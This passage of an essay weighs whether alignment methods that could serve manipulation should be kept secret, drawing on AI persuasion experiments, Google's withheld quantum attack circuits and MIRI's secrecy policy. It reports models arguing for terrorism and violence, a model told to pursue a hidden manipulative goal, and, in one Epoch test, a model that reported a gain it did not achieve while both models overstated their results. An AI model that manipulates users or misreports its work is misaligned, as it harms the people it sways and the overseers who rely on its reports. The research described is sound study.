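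The urgent loan message works in a similar way. Hurrying when an offer is about to end is often sensible, so a borrower who stopped doing it would lose some good deals. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication will do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of AI cases. In 2020 they had little experimental evidence on how well AI persuades people or how well warnings protect them, but there is much more now.

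### What manipulators can do without the method

Manipulators can use chatbots without seeing the secret mathematics, so publishing it would help them only to the extent that it adds to what chatbots can already do.

In the largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after a chat of about nine minutes, in which the model tried to change their minds. The most persuasive standard model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved opinions by 11.8 points compared with a control group. In one of the experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later.

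One of the best techniques was to tell the model to use plenty of facts and evidence. This raised the average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, though the most persuasive models then made more false claims. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that the same instruction made some models more persuasive but GPT models less so. In their experiments, with 19,145 participants, the average chatbot was still more persuasive than real campaign advertisements. Chatbots raised support for letting illegal immigrants qualify for cheaper college tuition by about 20 percentage points, while a video raised it by 13.5.

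Chatbots are now more persuasive than experts too. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations, in which AI beat elite debaters by 4.6 points and professional canvassers by 5.9. The 56 debaters, four of them world champions, had chosen the topics, researched them for about eight hours and stood to win up to £1,000. AI also persuaded people to give Save the Children 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than a control group did, while the canvassers raised donations by about 7 pence. AI's advantage over the debaters seems to come from writing more and faster, because it disappeared when the researchers held AI to human speed and length.

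Opinions on a survey scale are easy to change, but AI can also get people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked participants to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the second of two experiments, a conversation with AI made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign.

A manipulator also needs a model that will comply. FAR.AI, a research organisation, asked models to persuade a simulated user on 600 topics, from the merits of cake to kidnapping for ransom, and had another model judge whether each one tried. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) reports that many leading models complied even on the worst topics. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro argued for joining the terrorist group ISIS, and GPT-4o-mini argued for attacking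 strangers with a wrench. Claude 4 Opus, one of the more cautious models, still tried to persuade the user in about 30% of the most ethically fraught cases. People who can retrain a model can remove many of the refusals that remain.

These results cover models' willingness to persuade, not their success, and they go out of date quickly. After FAR.AI reported its findings to Google, a newer version of Gemini 2.5 became more than 50 percentage points less willing to argue for extreme positions. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote conspiracy theories, and that telling a model to give only accurate information made it far less effective at promoting them. Something like a software patch for manipulation is therefore possible, as long as the manipulator depends on a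 model that someone else controls.

### What an optimising method adds

Nobody seems to have measured how much a formal alignment method would add to this baseline. The closest evidence comes from the 2025 study, in which Hackenburg and colleagues built a system with the same parts as the loan example. They trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's mind. At every turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one predicted to change the person's mind most. The prediction model served as P, the selection step was the optimiser, and V was the change in belief.

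The technique added 2.3 points with open models, which anyone can download and modify. It added only about 0.6 with the leading commercial models, perhaps because their replies vary less and so leave less to choose from. The gain mattered most for the weakest models. One small open model rose from about 6 points to 9, level with a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. One would expect this in the Goldilocks zone, since the technique, which is already public, does most for people without access to a strong model.

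Knowing more about each person helped even less than the optimiser did. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave models information about the person's views, age, politics and so on, the effect rose by 0.4 points on average and never by more than 1. The argument for secrecy relies on a much larger gain from knowing someone in detail. However, the models had only nine demographic and political details and a short written reflection, which reveal far less about someone than years of private messages would. The researchers also think their optimiser understates what the technique could do, because it chose only among replies written under the same instructions. These results suggest modest uplift from today's methods, but they don't rule out a much larger one from a better model of the individual.

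They also measure all persuasion, including persuasion by true facts, but the argument for secrecy is about manipulation. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two in experiments at Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants made decisions about public policy, investments or health supplements. Some read information cards, while others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal and, in one version, instructions to use tactics such as guilt, fear and false urgency.

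In the policy conversations, the model used these tactics in 30.3% of replies when instructed to and in 8.8% when given only the goal. Yet the more manipulative version was no better at changing beliefs or behaviour on policy. It did better on one measure of belief in the investment task and on another in the health task. Crude pressure seems to add little in politics and perhaps more when people decide about their own money or health, which is closer to the loan website. The stakes were low, though, because researchers can't ethically cause participants serious harm.

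### From a theorem to a working tool

A theorem about choosing messages supplies neither V nor P. To make a working tool, a manipulator also needs data on how people respond, computing power, skilled staff and an audience.

A manipulator needs data on the kind of behaviour they want to change. In the petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between how well a strategy changed opinions and how well it got people to sign. Providing information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight ways to get signatures. A lender would therefore need a response model trained on records of which borrowers took which loans, not one trained on political opinions. Collecting enough data may not be very hard for a narrow task, since Li and Yin got useful predictions from fewer than a hundred participants per task.

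Computing power is a smaller problem. The open model that matched GPT-4o had eight billion parameters, and models of that size can run on a good laptop. Choosing among 12 replies requires generating roughly 12 times as much text, then scoring each reply.

The skill a manipulator needs depends on how deeply they want to change a model. Ball and Hackemann compare three levels of change. Filtering a model's original training data takes enormous resources and experts. Retraining a finished model takes moderate to high skill and computing power. Changing the hidden instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation takes almost no resources and works immediately. Someone who only wants a chatbot to favour one loan over another would start with those instructions, and no alignment theorem would help them change them.

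An audience is the hardest thing for a manipulator to get. Participants in these experiments were paid for their attention, and their conversations with the debaters and the AI lasted a median of 14 minutes. Few people would talk to an unknown lender's chatbot for that long. Persuasion also wears off, so a manipulator has to reach people repeatedly. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from the debating and canvassing experiments five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9.

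Even with daily access to people, a manipulator who has to stay hidden may achieve little. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people chatbots to use for eight weeks. One group's chatbot quietly argued against the user's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. These arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. Another group had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end, which moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger of AI persuasion to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone to have an openly persuasive conversation.

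This weakens the argument for secrecy but doesn't refute it. Because the baseline is only 1 point, a method that made hidden persuasion as strong as open persuasion would help manipulators enormously. The experiment also covered only one policy, and people may already have heard most of the arguments about it.

Real-world evidence about AI persuasion is scarce. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if every campaign and intelligence agency has access to superhuman persuasion, its effects ought to be visible by now, and finds no evidence of them. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also doubts that the ability to persuade turns easily into influence. Hackenburg and colleagues say there are reports of campaigns and covert operations using AI to talk with voters, but their use of AI doesn't show that it worked. However, a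 successful covert operation would try to leave no trace, so the lack of visible effects is weaker evidence about secret manipulation than about open campaigning.

### Which manipulators already have what they need

The main groups of possible manipulators differ most in what they lack. The table gives rough judgements, and individual firms or governments may vary a good deal.

| Manipulator | Data on people | Computing and staff | Audience | Likely uplift from publication |
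|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Conversations with their users | Plenty | Hundreds of millions of people | Small, unless a rival's method is much better |
| States | Public records, surveillance, data they can demand | Plenty in large states | State media, and chatbots they can regulate | Small for large states, greater for others |
| Advertisers | Records of clicks and purchases | Plenty in the largest firms | Whatever they can buy | Greatest for medium-sized firms |
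| Fraudsters | Mostly bought or stolen | Little, except in organised groups | Unsolicited messages | Small from a theorem, large from a finished tool |

Medium-sized advertisers are the manipulators most likely both to need a published method and to be able to use it. They can measure what customers do after each message and hire people who could follow a technical paper, but they are unlikely to invent a new method for modelling human values. Fraudsters have gained more from ordinary chatbots. The number of people available to write to victims used to limit the size of a scam, and an AI system that holds thousands of conversations at once removes that limit without help from alignment research.

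The best evidence of misuse concerns states and AI developers, the two groups that worry Ball and Hackemann most. The researchers count something as misuse only if it violates internationally recognised human rights, or serves a few powerful people at the expense of users who can't see or challenge what has happened.

Most of the examples of censorship come from China, where the law requires AI output to reflect "socialist core values". DeepSeek's chatbot and Baidu's Ernie Bot refuse to discuss the 1989 massacre in Tiananmen Square. Journalists watched another Chinese model, Yi-large, write an answer critical of President Xi and then replace it with a refusal, presumably because a filter had caught it. Western chatbots also give censored answers when people write to them in simplified Chinese, because the Chinese government has shaped so much of the text from which they learned the language.

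Their main example of a private owner is Elon Musk, who promised to "fix" answers he disliked from his company's chatbot, Grok. Grok then began promoting claims of a white genocide in South Africa, apparently because of changes to its hidden instructions. Some of these changes also led it to praise Hitler.

None of this required secret mathematics, which supports the view that publication would give these actors little. But Grok's praise of Hitler is evidence against that view. Its owner could change the model's politics in an afternoon but not precisely, and the result was a public scandal. A better alignment method might have produced a chatbot that promoted its owner's opinions without otherwise attracting attention. Owners who already have crude tools could still gain from a more exact one, and exactness is the main advantage formal methods are meant to offer.

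Ball and Hackemann nevertheless oppose stopping alignment research. They cite reports of people driven to suicide where chatbots had poor safeguards or none, and they expect criminals and terrorists to exploit models that lack safeguards. They add that an AI system with the wrong goals will do more direct damage as such systems act more independently. They take seriously the libertarian reply that adults should decide for themselves what to read, and that ways around a chatbot's restrictions protect freedom much as VPNs do under internet censorship. They also consider the objection that they exaggerate the danger, because governments can ban foreign models and democracies have laws against abuse. They answer that such laws work only where a state is willing and able to enforce them, and that many countries have none. Besides disclosure to auditors, they want competition among developers,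 better-informed users, and tests that reveal what a model suppresses even if its maker won't cooperate.

### What defenders would gain

Recent experiments give more reason for hope about warnings than Shevlane and Dafoe did. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) showed some participants a short notice before they talked to a persuasive chatbot. It said that people can instruct language models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present only one side of an issue. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings reduced the chatbot's effect on people's beliefs by about 48%. General trust in AI didn't fall significantly, which partly answers the worry that warnings make people doubt everything. The experiments did not test whether people also became less willing to accept good advice.

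The content of the warning matters. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to the same persuasive chatbot about policies on which earlier work had found people fairly easy to persuade. The chatbot moved opinions by 12.6 points without any notice and by 13.1 with a prominent label saying that the content came from AI. When participants could also read the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its purpose, the effect fell to 6.3. The plain label probably failed because nearly everybody already knew they were talking to a machine.

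Training can also help. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who had role-played the training of a language model had 42% lower odds of giving in to an AI persuader, although the result was only just statistically significant.

Human judgement can therefore be improved in a few minutes, at least for political topics. As a rough comparison, a warning reduced persuasion by about 6 points in one experiment, while the optimiser in the 2025 study added between 0.6 and 2.3. But unlike a software update, which removes a flaw and stays installed, a warning leaves half the effect, may lose its force as people get used to it, and has to appear at the right moment. A dishonest lender won't display one, so the law would have to require it or somebody else, such as the borrower's bank, would have to provide it.

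None of these protections needed the mathematics of a persuasion method. In Orchinik and Rand's second experiment, a general warning worked about as well as one that also revealed which side the chatbot would take. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr disclosed the chatbot's goal and instructions. The equivalent on the loan website would be telling the borrower that the system maximises the lender's profit, which reveals V but nothing about P. These results are a good reason to publish the goal of any system that talks to the public, but they don't justify publishing a response model.

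The response model would help most with detection. People are bad at noticing when a chatbot is misleading them. In the experiments with debaters and canvassers, the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated with whether participants felt lied to. A program that counts manipulative phrases wouldn't be enough either, since Akbulut and colleagues found that how often such tactics were used didn't consistently predict their success. To tell whether a message exploits someone, an auditor has to estimate how that person will react and how well the result serves them. With both V and P, an auditor could repeat the calculation for the two loans and show how far each message leaves the borrower from her best outcome.

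Attackers can also practise against a published detector. Shevlane and Dafoe describe Grover, a model built to write fake news so that its makers could learn to recognise it. After Grover's detector had filtered out the articles it could catch, the rest were harder to detect unless the detector could train on many of them. Some detection is also impractical even when it works. Checking phone calls for artificial voices might mean listening to everybody's calls and raising false alarms about real people.

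Publication could help regulators too. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, in force for chatbots since August 2026, requires providers to make sure people know they are talking to AI, but a similar notice had no effect in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. Article 5 bans certain manipulative practices, but only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A regulator who understood how a persuasion system works would know what evidence to demand, such as the candidate messages, the predicted reaction to each and the basis for choosing one. The EU's political advertising rules already require sponsors to give their names and, if they use personal data to target people, to explain the main targeting criteria. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest these rules as a better model for persuasive chatbots.

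Regulators don't need the method to be published, however. Ball and Hackemann point out that the AI Act already requires providers to disclose training methods and data to the authorities. Large online platforms, which would have to build many of the defences, employ researchers who might well discover the method themselves. Among defenders, too, publication would mainly help those who could use the method but would never have invented it, such as university groups, consumer organisations and small regulators. They could study how such systems work with just the equations and a response model fitted to volunteers. A model fitted to millions of real borrowers would add little to that research, but a dishonest lender could use it immediately.

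## How long does a withheld method stay secret?

Withholding a method protects people only until somebody else finds it, steals it or gives it away. That length of time is T in the rough calculation of whether secrecy is worthwhile, and owners usually have to guess it. A case from 2026 allows an unusually exact measurement. Researchers at Google announced a more efficient way to attack widely used cryptography and proved that they had it, but kept the details secret.

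### Google's withheld circuits

Elliptic-curve cryptography protects Bitcoin, Ethereum and much of the web. A user's private key is a large number d, and the public key is the point on a curve that results from adding a fixed point G to itself d times. Computing the public key from d is easy, but the system is secure only if recovering d from the public key is far too hard. A large enough quantum computer could recover d with Shor's algorithm, which dates from 1994, but nobody has built such a machine. Until someone does, researchers compare attacks by counting the logical qubits and Toffoli gates each would need. A logical qubit combines hundreds of physical qubits to correct errors, and Toffoli gates are resource-intensive basic operations that largely determine the running time.

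In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, published at the end of March 2026, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues announced two quantum circuits, or sequences of operations, for breaking a key on the curve that Bitcoin uses. One needs at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other at most 1,450 qubits and 70 million gates. The best earlier design by gate count needed about 200 million gates and roughly twice as many qubits. The team published these totals with a zero-knowledge proof that the circuits existed, but withheld the circuits.

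This broke with their usual practice, since members of the team had published in full their designs for attacking RSA, another common system. They reasoned that attackers need the circuits, while defenders need to know how much computing resource an attack would take. Anyone who overestimates that figure may put off the change to cryptography that resists quantum computers. Babbush and colleagues also cited the software custom of repairing a flaw before publishing it. Such an embargo usually lasts a few months, but researchers often wait longer when the flaw is in hardware or in a technical standard. Replacing the cryptography of a currency that nobody controls is at least as hard as fixing either of those, and abandoned coins can't be moved to safer addresses at all. More than 1.7 million bitcoins are locked by an old type of script that exposes the public key.

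Babbush and Neven (2026) wrote in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* that Google had discussed the disclosure with the US government, and they urged other research teams to do the same. Craig Gidney, who had found the more efficient method about a year before the secret came out, later wrote on his blog, in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026), that a quantum computer able to break real keys was unlikely to exist within years. But he gave it a chance of more than 10%, which is high enough to worry people who work in security. Hardware makers in particular might not switch in time.

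Given those odds, withholding the circuits was reasonable. Defenders lost little, because they could still learn what resources an attack would require. But an embargo makes sense only if it can last until the vulnerability is fixed. Google aims to complete its own move to safer cryptography by 2029, so the circuits would have had to stay secret for about three years. They stayed secret for 63 days, according to *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (Ivezic, 2026).

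### How the design came out

On 1 June, André Schrottenloher, a cryptographer at the French research institute Inria, published circuits that need nearly the same resources. *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) makes this comparison for one point addition, the step that an attack repeats and that uses most of its resources.

| Circuit for one point addition | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates |
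|---|---|---|
| Google, fewest qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewest qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million |
| Google, fewest gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewest gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million |

His circuits use about 1.5% more qubits and roughly a tenth fewer gates. A whole attack takes 28 additions, each of which also looks up precomputed points in a table three times, at a cost of 2¹⁶ gates per lookup. With his cheaper circuit, the total is

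28 × (1.86 million + 3 × 2¹⁶) ≈ 58 million Toffoli gates

The same formula gives about 64 million for Google's.

Google had already published the main idea, so Schrottenloher did not have to invent it. The part of a point addition that takes the most computation is a multiplication that overwrites one of its inputs, and earlier designs did this using division. Division in this kind of arithmetic uses the extended Euclidean algorithm, which shrinks one pair of numbers step by step while building up a second pair that yields the answer. A quantum computer must be able to reverse each step, so it can't simply discard intermediate values, and storing them all takes up qubits.

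In October 2025, five months before the announcement, Khattar, Shutty and colleagues had described a more efficient way to do this in *Verifiable Quantum Advantage via Optimized DQI Circuits* (2025). Several of them, including Gidney and Babbush, also worked on the withheld circuits. Their design uses one circuit to shrink the first pair of numbers and keep a compact record of the steps, and another to replay the record and build the second pair. They were working with polynomials on a problem unrelated to breaking keys, but the technique also works for whole numbers. For numbers of n bits, Schrottenloher's record takes about 2.12n qubits and the second pair takes 2n, for a total of at least 4.12n. His finished design uses about 4.36n, and Google had announced that its own used about 4.5n.

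The announcement also helped in smaller ways. Babbush and colleagues acknowledged that the statement they proved gave away two facts about their circuits, including that these processed the key several bits at a time using tables of precomputed points. They thought neither fact would surprise an expert. But Schrottenloher could also see from their paper that they had used the standard form of Shor's algorithm, not a compressed version he had helped develop. He therefore knew which approach to use and what total to aim for.

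Gidney had expected this. He wrote that secrets are contagious, because circuits for different purposes share the same adders, multipliers and tables, so an improvement to one improves the others. The team knew that anyone could put its papers together, and it didn't expect the secret to last the year. Google would have had to suppress a paper on a harmless subject months earlier to keep the circuits hidden for longer. A method for serving people's interests would be hard to keep secret for the same reason. Its response model would share ingredients with recommendation systems, customer analytics and research on persuasion, and the people who work on those publish for their own reasons.

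### Why Gidney gave up on secrecy

Gidney thought the method would have come out soon even without the October paper, partly because announcing a solution while refusing to show it attracts outsiders. Quantum computing is a tiny field, and he guessed that such an announcement could multiply the number of people working on the problem by a hundred.

Google's paper led directly to an open contest to design a point-addition circuit with the lowest score, calculated as the number of qubits multiplied by the number of Toffoli gates. The contest began on 30 May, two days before Schrottenloher published. Long, Pender and colleagues (2026) report in *ECDSA.Fail* that more than a hundred people took part with the help of AI agents, and that in eight weeks the best score fell by 86%, to half of Google's. The contest's task was a little easier than Google's because one of the two points was known in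 advance, but a version without this advantage still scored about a third below Google's circuit. By November, eight months after the announcement, the withheld circuits were no longer the best available. A published estimate for the whole attack, which Guang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) took as their starting point in *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?*, was about 1,450 qubits and 40 million gates.

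Gidney also argued, as Bostrom had, that knowing a solution exists can be enough to find one. He gave the example of George Dantzig, who as a student solved two open problems in statistics because he mistook them for homework. Google's announcement revealed that a solution existed and also gave exact totals, so a rival could tell when they had matched it.

His remaining reason is that if people prove they have a dangerous method, criminals and governments learn whom to threaten. Gidney used the cryptographers' joke term "rubber-hose cryptanalysis", which means beating a person until they talk. If quantum computers able to run the circuits already existed, he wrote, it would be idiotic to advertise that only you knew how to carry out attacks with far fewer resources. The same would apply to a small alignment group that announced it could steer people's behaviour with great precision, especially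 in a country where the state could demand the method.

He concluded that the benefits were negligible and that "We should just publish openly." Schrottenloher published everything, including the code, so that others could reproduce the result, and declined to discuss Google's arguments. Ivezic adds that planners can now check the figures themselves, without relying on a proof whose software had turned out to contain bugs.

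No harm followed from the failure, since no machine can run the circuits yet. The case is therefore good evidence of how long a secret lasts but poor evidence of how much harm follows from losing one. It also tests a particular kind of secrecy, in which the owners announce the result and hide the method. Owners who say nothing don't attract attention to the problem or reveal to rivals that it can be solved. But Google wanted to warn people, so it had to announce the result. The owners of an alignment method would have a similar problem if they wanted customers or governments to trust it.

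### Secrets that lasted for years

Public-key cryptography was first invented in secret. In 1970, James Ellis of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, showed that two people could in principle communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. His colleagues Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson found practical methods in 1973 and 1974. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, working outside the agency, published the idea in 1976 with a method equivalent to Williamson's. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman reinvented Cocks's method, now known as RSA, in 1977. The idea had stayed secret for more than six years, and each practical method for two to four years. GCHQ didn't reveal that it had been first until 1997.

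Hardly anyone outside government studied cryptography in the early 1970s, and those who did had no reason to think GCHQ had found anything. What happened inside GCHQ also qualifies Gidney's point about knowing that a solution exists. Ellis's colleagues knew for three years that public-key encryption was possible in principle and still couldn't do it. Cocks, who had studied number theory, worked out his method in an evening by his own account. Knowing that a solution exists helps people with the right background most, and a public announcement reaches far more of them than an internal report does.

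It's less clear what the secrecy achieved. As far as outsiders know, GCHQ made little use of the invention in those years. Public-key cryptography later became the basis of secure online shopping and banking, so keeping it secret may mainly have delayed a technology that protects people.

Nuclear fission is a better example of secrecy that kept something from an enemy. After news of the discovery spread in January 1939, the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues not to publish experiments on whether a splitting uranium atom releases enough neutrons to split others, which would make a chain reaction possible. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused, and that was enough to defeat the voluntary agreement. The group published an estimate of the number of neutrons in April, and that same month physicists in Hamburg and Göttingen alerted the German authorities to the possibilities.

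A second attempt at secrecy went better. From 1940, American physicists sent papers on fission to a committee that could hold them back, and the journals cooperated. The finding that very pure graphite absorbs few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor, stayed secret. In Germany, Walther Bothe measured graphite that contained impurities and found that it absorbed too many neutrons. The German project relied instead on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much Bothe's error mattered, but a published American measurement would probably have exposed it.

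Attentive readers can learn something when a group that has published regularly stops. In 1942, Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist serving in the air force, looked through foreign journals for responses to his work on fission. He found that the leading American and British researchers had stopped publishing on the subject, concluded that their work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project. If an alignment organisation suddenly stopped releasing papers on how people respond to messages, a competitor could likewise conclude that the work had become secret.

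Soviet intelligence had other sources as well, including Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the American bomb and passed on details of its design. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, four years after the first American test. Secrecy doesn't explain that whole interval, since the Soviet Union also had to find uranium and build reactors and factories. A leaked method for influencing people could be in use much sooner, because a manipulator needs data and an audience but nothing that takes years to build.

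### A simple model of the delay

These cases differ in how many people were in a position to find the secret and how likely each was to succeed. Suppose that k groups are capable of finding a withheld method and that each has a chance p of doing so in any given month, independently of the others. The expected time before one of them finds it is then roughly

expected delay ≈ 1/(kp) months

If ten groups each have a 5% chance per month of finding the method, the expected delay is 1/(10 × 0.05), or two months. If an announcement increases the number of groups to forty, the delay falls to half a month. If learning that a solution exists also raises each group's chance, the delay is shorter still.

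In the earlier example, secrecy was worthwhile only if it lasted more than two years. That requires kp to stay below about 4% a month, for example four groups with a 1% chance each. This is plausible for an obscure problem that nobody has advertised. GCHQ's idea lasted about 80 months, as we would expect if kp were a little over 1% a month.

The actual delay can differ greatly from the average by chance. The probability that the secret survives for t months is about e^(−kpt), so with ten groups at 5% a month each, it is 37% after two months, 5% after six and about 1 in 400 after a year. A secret with an expected delay of six months would come out within two months more than a quarter of the time. Google's 63 days are therefore compatible with a fairly wide range of values for kp, and the October paper probably raised kp.

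The model exaggerates the effect of adding groups because it treats them all as equally able, when most newcomers know less than the specialists already working on the problem. If Gidney's hundredfold increase turned ten groups into a thousand, each with a 5% chance, the expected delay would be about 15 hours, which is too short to design and test a circuit. The groups also aren't independent, because they read the same papers, and p rises for all of them when a missing ingredient is published.

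The formula also leaves out everyone who already knows the secret. Theft, leaks and staff who take what they know to another employer can all end it without any rediscovery. If n people know the method and each has a chance r of letting it out in a given month, then

expected delay ≈ 1/(kp + nr) months

Suppose twenty people know the method and r is 1%. With ten groups at 5%, leaks shorten the delay only from 2 months to 1.4. But if the method is obscure and kp is only 1%, they shorten it from 100 months to fewer than 5. Leaks matter most for the secrets that outsiders would take longest to find. An organisation with an original method gains more from limiting how many people know it than from anything it does about rivals, although fewer people will then be able to find mistakes in the method.

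The owners also cannot always tell when someone else has found the method. Schrottenloher published, but another finder might prefer to use the method quietly. Diffie and Hellman could not have known that GCHQ had already found theirs. A manipulator who rediscovered a way to predict people's reactions would have good reason to hide it from regulators and competitors, and the original owners might keep withholding the method after secrecy had stopped protecting anyone.

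### Does AI shorten the delay?

AI could shorten the delay by making each group more likely to succeed, or by allowing one person to do the work of several groups. The most direct test so far suggests that it doesn't yet do this for every kind of method. The research group Epoch AI asked two models to reinvent a recent training technique that neither had seen, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Each model had 3,000 hours of specialised processor time and no internet access, and had to beat a strong existing method (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*).

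OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, or 35% if the slowdown in training is ignored. That gain seems to have come from methods the model had already learned. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came up with a technique that brought no improvement, although the model reported one. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and their reports made the results sound more original than they were.

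Newer models still fell short, even though their training data probably included the technique. GPT-6 Astra did best, by partly rebuilding it from memory. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but stopped after several experiments gave disappointing results. So even if the idea behind a withheld method leaks, anyone who wants to use it may need skilled people to make it work.

A team based at Princeton found similar weaknesses when it gave AI agents six days, thousands of dollars and the research questions from two unpublished papers. According to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the original authors reviewed the agents' two papers and rejected both. The agents had proposed some impressive directions but dropped their most ambitious goals within a day and left more than half of their budget for running the models unspent. The reviewers knew they were judging AI's work and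 may have preferred their own approach.

The record in mathematics is very different. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, by Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, refuted two standard assumptions about how hard certain basic computing problems are. A model inside Anthropic produced the proof in October 2026. In November, a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. A system that can do this could presumably also rediscover many theorems that somebody is keeping secret.

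The contrast probably comes from how easily results can be checked. A computer can verify a formal proof step by step, so a model can try thousands of approaches and keep what works. Training experiments are slow and noisy, and a lucky run can look like a discovery. The contest to design quantum circuits also had an automatic checker, which Long and colleagues partly credit for the agents' progress. They found no sign that an agent had thought of applying the idea in Google's October paper before Schrottenloher showed how. This is weak evidence about what AI can do, because he published only days after the contest began, when few people had joined. After his paper came out, agents quickly built and refined the design. Later, people working with agents combined older ideas into a structurally new circuit that lowered the best score by another 16%.

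AI also makes rival groups more likely to succeed at around the same time. When many of them use the same few models, a better model raises all their chances at once. Something like this may have happened at Anthropic and OpenAI before December 2026, when they announced that each had separately found weaknesses in cryptography now in use.

How long an alignment method stays secret depends largely on which part its owners withhold. AI is best at rediscovering formal methods, because a theorem can be checked, and a group that announces "we can prove that this system never does X" has told others exactly what to prove. A response model can also be tested by comparing its predictions with what people did, and many advertisers have both the records to do this and a commercial reason to improve the model. A value function is harder to test, since no quick experiment shows whether it describes what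 people really care about. It would probably stay secret longest, although a manipulator who wants to sell the worse loan has the least use for it.

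## Which alignment groups have withheld research, and what came of it?

Other researchers matched Google's circuits within months, so outsiders now have a good idea of what the company withheld. Alignment groups have kept research secret for far longer, and most of it is still secret. Two of them, MIRI and Conjecture, have published their rules on secrecy, and several people who worked at MIRI have described the effects. Both groups wanted to avoid speeding up AI progress, and neither gave manipulation as a reason. Their experience is therefore most useful as evidence of the problems secrecy causes for the people who practise it.

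### MIRI's policy

MIRI announced its policy of "nondisclosed-by-default" research in November 2018 in *2018 update* (Soares, 2018), a post by Nate Soares, then its executive director. MIRI would keep most results internal "unless there is an explicit decision to release those results". It would usually make that decision because it expected the release to improve safety in some specific way. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that the policy was useful at least because it would generate data about the consequences.

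The policy covered a project MIRI had begun in 2017. Most modern AI systems learn by gradient descent, which adjusts the numbers in a neural network little by little to reduce its errors. These systems often work well, but people struggle to understand how. MIRI wanted an equally broadly applicable alternative that people could understand from the start. Soares disclosed that the team wrote much of its code in the programming language Haskell, but gave few other technical details.

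Soares explained the fear of speeding up AI by comparing alignment theory to interval arithmetic and probability theory. Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds its answers, so the square root of 2 might come out as 1.414. Interval arithmetic gives two numbers, such as 1.414 and 1.415, and guarantees that the true answer lies between them. This makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, so its inventor could safely publish it. The people who developed machine learning, by contrast, relied heavily on probability theory, even though a programmer can build an image classifier without thinking much about it. Soares thought a good theory of alignment might turn out like either one, and that nobody could tell which in advance. He therefore wanted long, potentially very long, delays before any release.

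MIRI also hoped that secrecy would help its researchers think. Soares reported that he and others had been avoiding ideas whose consequences they hadn't yet worked through. When MIRI held retreats where everyone agreed to keep the discussions private, the researchers said they thought more freely and explored more widely. Under the new policy, they could share an idea with colleagues and worry about its dangers only if they wanted to publish it.

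Some of Soares's other reasons had little to do with danger. MIRI was in a hurry, and writing papers takes time. He also compared its unfinished ideas to the notebooks of the physicist Michael Faraday, which were of little use to most scientists until James Clerk Maxwell turned their contents into equations. Because these reasons applied even to harmless ideas, when MIRI published nothing on a subject, outsiders couldn't tell whether it had found something dangerous, something half-finished or nothing at all.

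Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit and assess researchers, get criticism from visitors and persuade donors that its work deserved support. It would also do less to speed up other people's research. Even so, he expected MIRI's own research to go significantly faster overall.

### What became of the research

Two years later, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that the project had "largely failed". He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work, partly because it was moving too slowly, so any speedup from secrecy had not been enough.

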